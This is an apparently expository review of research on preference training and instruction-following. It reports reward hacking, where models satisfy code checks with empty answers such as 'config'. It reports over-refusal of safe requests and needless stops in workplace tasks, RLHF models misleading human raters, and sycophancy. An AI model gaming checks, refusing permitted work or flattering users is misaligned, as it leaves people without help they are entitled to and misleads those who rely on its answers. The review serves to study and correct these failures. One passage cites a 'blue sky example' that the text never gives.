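Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and response quality separately in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026). Constraint satisfaction was the share of IFBench prompts for which the answer passed the programs' checks. For response quality, language models rated how well the answer dealt with the user's request, from 1 to 10.

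The researchers first tested leading models, averaging three model judges' ratings of response quality. Models that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality responses. In a follow-up test, all the models answered the requests well without the constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that earned 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but earned 2.00.

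On IFBench, a model that gives a full answer but misses an odd constraint scores lower than one that meets the constraint by abandoning the request, even though many users would prefer the full answer.

Yoon and colleagues then ran the training themselves on five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, including the 8B Tülu model. They used about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers.

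| Average of five set-ups | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Code rewards alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Code rewards with the correction | 34.64 | 4.59 |

When rewards came only from code that checked the constraints, models in every set-up satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers, which is an example of reward hacking. One prompt asked what a Python function did and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. Before training, a model gave a sensible three-sentence explanation. After training, it replied with the single word "config". Both answers passed the check. Asked to define four musical forms in a list with unusual bullet points, the trained model produced the bullet points and the four names, but no definitions. Quality fell most with constraints on word choice, which the models had the most trouble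 with before training. In the smallest set-up, the average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody can write a good summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where a model went from failing the check to passing it, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it had already been passing. The second loss was avoidable, because the same model had met those constraints with a better answer.

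The Olmo 3 models, whose last training stage included code-based rewards for satisfying constraints, show the same pattern. In all three pairs of released models that Yoon and colleagues tested, constraint satisfaction rose over that stage and response quality fell. The stage also covered other tasks, so these pairs do not isolate the effect of the constraint rewards. However, the drop in quality is consistent with the fall in both Olmo models' AlpacaEval scores over the same stage.

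### A correction based on likelihood

Yoon and colleagues derive their correction from Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the answer, then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every answer, so it does not affect which one is best. The code check stands in for the first term, which is high when the answer meets the constraints. The second term is the probability of the answer given the request alone, and the code reward leaves it out. For example, the word "config" would be a very improbable reply to someone who only asked what a function does.

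The missing term is easy to estimate because developers already keep a copy of the starting model for the KL penalty. They can give that copy the request without the constraints and compute the average log probability of the answer's tokens. But simply adding a reward for high probability led to another kind of reward hacking. The smallest model began to repeat itself, since repetition is easy to predict. Its answers grew to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

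CALIF, the method the researchers settled on, therefore uses a range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The range runs from the average log probability of the constrained answer up to that of the unconstrained answer, both measured given the request alone. During training, an answer below the range gets the ordinary code reward. An answer within the range that meets at least one constraint gets an extra 0.1. An answer above the range gets nothing, because it is probably repetitive. The bonus is small, but when every answer to a prompt passes the code check, only their positions relative to the range can distinguish them.

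CALIF kept response quality at its original level and retained 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Three other tests use language models to grade answers against requirements, many of which code cannot check. CALIF improved 40 of 45 scores on these tests, while code rewards alone improved 14.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as CALIF. On the smallest model, multiplying the penalty by 50 brought quality back to 3.98 but left constraint satisfaction at 23.0, barely above the 22.2 from before training. CALIF reached 28.8 with about the same quality. Another alternative gave the bonus to answers that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated highly. On the Tülu model, it produced slightly higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9 against 29.8), and it required running the judge throughout training.

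No people rated these answers. This hardly affects the main finding, because even a crude judge could tell that "config" explains nothing. But a model judge could miss a modest decline in quality that users would notice, so the claim that CALIF preserves quality is less secure.

### Adding a judge for what code cannot check

A short program cannot check tone, relevance or suitability for a child. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) therefore used code only for length, format and keywords. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checked the remaining constraints, which made up about 78% of the total in their 22,000 training instructions.

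Each checker was first tested on pairs of answers in which one followed the instruction better. When the answers differed only in length, format or keywords, code picked the better one 61% of the time and QwQ, a language model, 32%. When they differed only in style or content, code was right 13% of the time and QwQ 48%. Ties presumably counted as errors, which would explain why some scores were far below 50%. QwQ was especially poor at checking length and keywords, perhaps because language models count badly.

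Peng and colleagues then trained the 8B Tülu model from its supervised stage, using both checkers. Its strict IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5, higher than the 79.7 of the finished Tülu 3 model, which had trained on about 271,000 preference pairs. With code checks alone it reached only 74.7, even though code can check everything in IFEval. The researchers suggest this is because code left most of the constraints in the training data unchecked. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, also rose, from 7.9 to 22.0, but stayed far below the finished Tülu model's 39.9.

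### From an instruction to a checklist

Peng and colleagues' method depends on instructions with constraints attached, but most users do not write such instructions and leave much of what they want implicit. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes a way to extract requirements from any instruction.

1. Four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction, some better than others.
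2. A 72B Qwen model reads the instruction and these answers, and lists the ways an answer could fail. It writes each as a yes-or-no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the list asks whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete.
3. The researchers add one question to every list, on whether the answer addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. Without it, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.
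4. The model in training writes two answers to the instruction.
5. The 72B model scores each answer on each question from 0 to 100. It does so 25 times, and the software takes the average. If code can settle a question exactly, the 72B model also writes a program, whose result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score.
6. The weighted average over all the questions gives the answer's total score. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, and train with DPO on the higher-scoring answer over the lower.

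The researchers call this reinforcement learning, but because the training step is DPO, it is preference training on synthetic labels.

The weights can decide which answer scores higher. In the blue sky example, A and B each meet three of the four requirements, so they would tie if all four counted equally. If the explanation had a weight of 100 and the others 50 each, A would score 80 and B 60, so A would be preferred despite having one sentence too many.

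The researchers applied the method to 130,000 real prompts and trained the same 7B Qwen assistant. They compared the result with versions trained on pairs chosen by two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, and its score here is the share of answers that met all of them. InFoBench splits each instruction into separate requirements and reports the share met. On Arena-Hard, a model judge compares answers with those of an early GPT-4.

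| Training | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 | 72.5 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 | 68.0 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 | 70.2 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 | 72.6 |

Training with checklists raised the assistant's scores by about 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. The advantage over the two learned reward models was less consistent. Checklists beat the better one by 4.9 points on FollowBench but only 0.6 on InFoBench, while Skywork was half a point ahead on Arena-Hard and did much better on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is fair for tests of constraints but not for tests of overall preference. Even on constraints, the comparison somewhat favours checklists, because FollowBench and InFoBench grade answers much as the checklist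 method does.

On FollowBench, the gain from checklists was largest for constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. The share of answers that met all such constraints rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with checklists and fell to 52.8% with Skywork. But Skywork was considerably better than the checklists at predicting which of two answers is preferable on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A reward model can therefore predict preferences well but still work poorly for training a model to follow instructions.

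With 25 ratings per question, the method took about four days on eight GPUs. Using five ratings cut the time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that used checklist scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. It had 402 prompts, each with about seven requirements that experts had selected. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. Scores on eight of IFEval's nine groups of constraints held steady or improved by up to 4.5 points.

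Code checks whether an answer meets a request's explicit requirements, where a program can test them. Preference judgements measure an answer's overall usefulness, so a good explanation can make up for a broken length limit. Checklists partly measure both, but a language model selects the items, sets their weights and, in most cases, checks the answer against them.

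## Tests of toxicity and unnecessary refusal

InstructGPT's toxicity tests show that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following harmful ones, unless it is trained to treat those as exceptions.

Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue 5,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API. They sampled about equally from every level of prompt toxicity, so the scores are higher than they would be on the full set. They tested each half-sentence with no instruction, with an instruction to complete it politely and respectfully, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives average toxicity scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

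| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Supervised only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and its average toxicity score was 16% lower. Without an instruction, it had no clear advantage. When told to be offensive, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, even if the half-sentence it had to complete was harmless. With 6 billion parameters, the gap was wider still: InstructGPT scored 0.512 and GPT-3 scored 0.261.

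Labellers rated outputs for 1,729 of the prompts, with and without the instruction to be respectful, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores. They rated the supervised model's continuations the least toxic, but also found them the least plausible and liked them least. The researchers suspect that the model wrote very short or broken text.

Training to follow instructions would produce this pattern. GPT-3's average score varied by only 0.054 across the three conditions, while InstructGPT's varied by 0.204, nearly four times as much. A half-sentence with no instruction is effectively a request to continue it, and a natural continuation of a hostile sentence is often hostile. Because the labellers put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, they could prefer offensive text if the user had asked for it. The supervised model scored only 0.256 when told to be offensive,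 so the preference stage probably accounts for most of InstructGPT's extra toxicity in that condition.

These prompts are very different from those in ordinary use. In responses to customers' prompts, labellers found sexual content, violence and insults to protected groups too rarely to reveal a difference between the models.

InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested both models on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of paired sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". They measured the entropy of each model's choice between the two sentences, which is 1 bit if the model gives them equal probability and 0 if it gives one sentence all the probability. Lower entropy counts as more bias. With no instruction, GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored 0.735 and 0.737 on Winogender and 0.410 and 0.413 on CrowS-Pairs. Telling InstructGPT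 to be respectful lowered its scores to 0.696 and 0.243. However, entropy also falls when a model gives more probability to the sentence that goes against the stereotype, and the researchers found no clear pattern except that InstructGPT favored one sentence more strongly.

### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together

Ouyang and colleagues left it to later work to train a model to refuse requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models for both helpfulness and harmlessness and measured how much the two aims conflicted.

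Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to make the model misbehave, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and chose the more harmful reply. In training, the researchers treated the other reply as the better one. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

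Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance (50%) on the other kind, so they had learned something that systematically put the answers in the wrong order. A reward model that has only learned that more help is better will score a workable robbery plan above a polite refusal.

Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved this, especially in large models. The team trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of comparison, and their accuracy depended less on the exact mixture. In a related test, counting each harmlessness comparison ten times as much lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues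 suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can score each kind by a different standard.

The researchers then used PPO to train one set of policies for helpfulness alone and another for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found it far easier to get harmful replies from the helpfulness-only policies. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the combined model as "significantly more harmless". The effect on toxicity is less certain. Toxic language was only one of the harms the crowdworkers tried to provoke, and Bai and colleagues did not run a standard toxicity benchmark, so none of their figures can be compared with InstructGPT's 25%.

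Their bias results resemble InstructGPT's. After RLHF, the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group in the test, but differences between the groups remained. In a test of which occupations the models associated with men and women, the biases followed nearly the same pattern as before RLHF but were somewhat stronger. The researchers think they were stronger because RLHF makes outputs less varied. When they made the outputs of the model from before RLHF less random, its bias scores rose to about the same level.

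### How harmlessness training leads to refusals

Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the human data, but their helpfulness scores were unremarkable. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

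"I can't answer that" is an adequate reply to almost any harmful request, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. The way Bai and colleagues collected data made unnecessary refusals more likely. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, so the data had few examples of a harmful request handled well. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but the model learned from their comparisons only what to avoid.

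A model may refuse safe requests when it cannot reliably tell them from harmful ones. Suppose a useful answer to a safe request gets a reward of 1, an answer to a harmful request gets −10, and a refusal gets 0. If one in ten requests of a certain kind is harmful, answering them all gets an average reward of 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. Refusing them all is then the better policy, even though nine in ten are safe. A model that could tell the requests apart would not have to refuse the safe ones to avoid answering the harmful ones, which may be why larger models had less of this problem.

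Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but some needless refusals remained. When they asked the final model who the most beautiful person was, it apologised and replied that it had no opinion on such matters. However, it fully answered some more sensitive questions, such as whether people with mental illness are crazy.

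When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they still preferred the helpfulness-only model to the combined one. But the loss of helpfulness depended on the prompts. In a separate test on prompts from professional writers, crowdworkers preferred the combined model's answers to the writers' own 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpfulness-only model. Few of those prompts were sensitive, so the combined model had little reason to refuse.

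### Measuring refusals of safe requests

XSTest is a standard test of over-refusal, which is when a model refuses requests that are safe to answer. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which in programming means stopping a running program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse both this and its unsafe counterpart. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

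*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model refused 76.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 9.2% of its safe ones after supervised training on a fixed refusal message. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that adding a prompt designed to elicit psychologically informed refusals made one model refuse more requests of both kinds. Its refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5% (39 more requests), but its refusals of safe requests also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0% (27 more).

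*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading models it covers score close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal tests, so it also uses OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of safe requests that look unsafe. Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of these requests. A separate filter blocked 17.4%, and the model itself refused only 6.2%. Only the 6.2% reflects how the developer trained the model to respond, although the user gets no answer in either case.

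Bai and colleagues tested a filter of this kind in 2022. It compared a model's internal activity on a new request with its activity on ordinary requests. Given one ordinary and one harmful request, it rated the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time. This rose to 94% after the filter had seen ten harmful examples.

The method of counting refusals can also change the result. In the study that produced the OR-Bench-Hard figures, a search for typical refusal phrases across its tests counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, but model judges that read the replies counted only 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opened with such a phrase and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the phrase search missed some refusals because they were worded conversationally, so it counted 7.0% while the judges counted 11.5%.

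Refusal rates in specialised fields vary widely. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested biology research prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign ones 91.7% of the time, though there were only 12 of these, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the full set, but this low rate is not necessarily a good sign, because it means the model also answered nearly all of the borderline prompts. Some models were very sensitive to wording. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing.

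A few months later, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) asked newer models to reason about laboratory procedures and modify them. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. The two tests used different prompts, so they don't establish that Claude models became less cautious about biology in general. The results also show that a single refusal rate for a model, even within one field, means very little.

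Excess caution can also stop a model from acting. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests models in workplace situations where they must go ahead with an action or hold back. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. After each unnecessary stop, an operator has to check the situation and restart the task.

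None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training, because commercial models also differ in their supervised data, hidden instructions and filters. Any of these can cause a refusal.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

For years, developers mostly trained models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. In August 2025 OpenAI described an alternative, which it had used for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that the older training makes a model's response depend too much on how the user's intentions appear. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks when the wording was neutral, but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. A user who was refused could therefore get detailed instructions by rephrasing the question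 neutrally.

Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead. In the supervised stage, a model reads OpenAI's safety policy along with the request. After reasoning about it, the model answers fully, gives only general information that is safe to share, or declines with a short reason and suggests alternatives. The model being trained learns to reproduce this reasoning and answer without seeing the policy.

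In the reinforcement learning stage, reward models give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. Suppose a full but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. Useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal also raise the helpfulness score, so the model can still earn a reward when it shouldn't do what the user asked.

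OpenAI changed its policy to match. The old policy ruled out anything that resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

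Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when it was clearly benign or clearly malicious. Among the safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and unclear prompts and by more than 1 point on malicious ones, on a scale of 1 to 4.

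The smaller gain on benign prompts is more relevant to over-refusal than the largest gain, which was on malicious prompts. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety information 2 and a concrete alternative 3, so a model can gain a point or two on malicious prompts by refusing more informatively. This may be better for the user, but it doesn't reduce over-refusal.

Human reviewers also preferred the new approach in a test on 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them or seeing OpenAI's policy.

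| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method. In that pair, helpfulness clearly improved and safety was no worse.

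The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The only setback in the controlled pair was a slight rise in unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these answers were mostly of low severity.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. This approach is similar to the "hostage negotiator" behavior that Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022.

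### The stage where a harmless tendency appears

Refusal rates for finished models don't show which stage of training made them cautious. The saved copies of Olmo models offer some evidence, although from an unusual test. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user plans to toss a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, so the next word is still the user's, and a fair coin should make heads and tails equally likely.

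Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and varied their order and which side of the coin selected each, making 400 messages. The harmless-option bias is the average probability of the result that selects the harmless task minus that of the result that selects the harmful one. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was about +0.10 both for the base model and after supervised fine-tuning. After DPO it rose to about +0.40, which corresponds to a 70% chance that the coin selects the harmless task. The last stage of reinforcement learning raised it further when the message was in the model's chat format and otherwise left it unchanged.

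The Olmo 3 32B Think model also went through DPO, but its bias stayed near the base model's level at every stage. Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data. The Instruct pairs rank chat answers, so they show how an assistant should behave, whereas the Think pairs contrast a strong model's reasoning with a weak one's. This explanation is plausible, but the two models' earlier training also differed, and nobody has yet tested it by swapping their preference data.

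When Nguyen computed predictions from the base model's intermediate layers, the bias reached +0.31 before the final layers mostly cancelled it. Supervised fine-tuning removed this internal bias, and DPO brought it back at about twice the strength.

The coin test does not measure refusal, and Nguyen did not test whether models with a larger bias refuse more safe requests. But the bias seems related to how the models respond as assistants. Nguyen asked six other chat models directly which of two tasks they would rather perform, and they always chose the harmless one. The harmful tasks they rejected most strongly also tended to produce the largest bias in the coin test. Fine-tuning on harmful advice, such as bad medical or risky financial advice, weakened the bias in two Qwen models. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the medical advice removed the bias and the financial advice reversed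 it. The training examples contained no coin tosses, and the users in them made only ordinary requests.

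## Experiments on what raters miss

A wrong figure in a report does an operator little harm if the person checking it catches it, but a good deal more if a client does. People's approval of an answer is useful here only if they tend to approve correct ones. Researchers can test whether they do by using tasks where the right answer is already known.

### Approval before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Each problem had 34 automatic tests on average, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

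The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, and this reward agreed with their verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

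Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the story available to read. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. None of the raters knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
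|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The best-known figures in that column, rises of 24.1 for stories and 18.3 for programs, are in percentage points. They mean that evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs after RLHF than before. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted more than half of the wrong outputs.

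Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their higher error rate. Nor was the rise limited to a few gullible people, since error rates went up for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up. When the researchers used the correct labels as the reward instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

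### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could not check answers against it and could only reward arguments that sounded good. Under these conditions, the model being trained had almost no way to learn to answer correctly.

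Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text.

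The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They point out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters have no time to check long sources. The second point has some force, since a 5,000-token story takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute and the evaluators had three. But it does not explain why the model being trained should have to answer questions about text it had not seen. Few developers would deliberately train a model that way.

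The critique covers only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the errors that remained after their training may still have become more convincing. Even then, people could accept fewer wrong answers overall. If wrong answers fell from 51 in 100 to 28, as in their rerun, and the share of them that people accept rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, people would accept about 20 wrong answers instead of 24.

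The programming result is weakened less. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The result still depends on ten students and a reward based on two easy tests, which is RLHF only in a loose sense. Current models are also far better at problems of this size, but people now give them longer tasks, and a reader can check less of a longer task in ten minutes.

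The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to spot. It is better evidence that training can raise approval without removing an error when the reward cannot reflect that error.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and used a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer the crowdworker had chosen. This model predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

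Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They used these prompts to test the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on the same comparisons. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The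 agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat the poem mistake and to praise an argument because the user liked it. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

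In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer an explanation that fits these mixed results. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made a model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

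Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time. The reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.5 lower on the other 65%. With β at 0.5, the formula for the ideal policy raises the agreement rate to 40% on the first group and lowers it to 8% on the second. The overall rate is almost unchanged at 19.6%, even though sycophancy has doubled on 35% of the prompts. With a different mix of prompts, the overall rate could rise or fall.

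Preferring agreement is also not always a mistake, since some users are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues separated the cases by having a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human judges 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used.

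| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was strongest where it was warranted, so some of what Sharma and colleagues found was probably not sycophancy. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with users whose moral or interpersonal claims were wrong. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured disagreement in such cases. The bias towards flattery in human feedback therefore varies, and developers can change how much of it they collect by choosing different raters and instructions.

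### Whether a label records a preference

InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed with one another, but a more basic test is whether each person's ratings are consistent. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. People scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale in PRISM, and the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 in PluriHarms.

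Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, as 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM did. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material and attributed 57% to people having no real opinion. Another 32% seemed to come from people forming an opinion on the spot, for instance by treating a neutral answer about a celebrity as balanced one time and evasive the next.

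PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about half that amount, though Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

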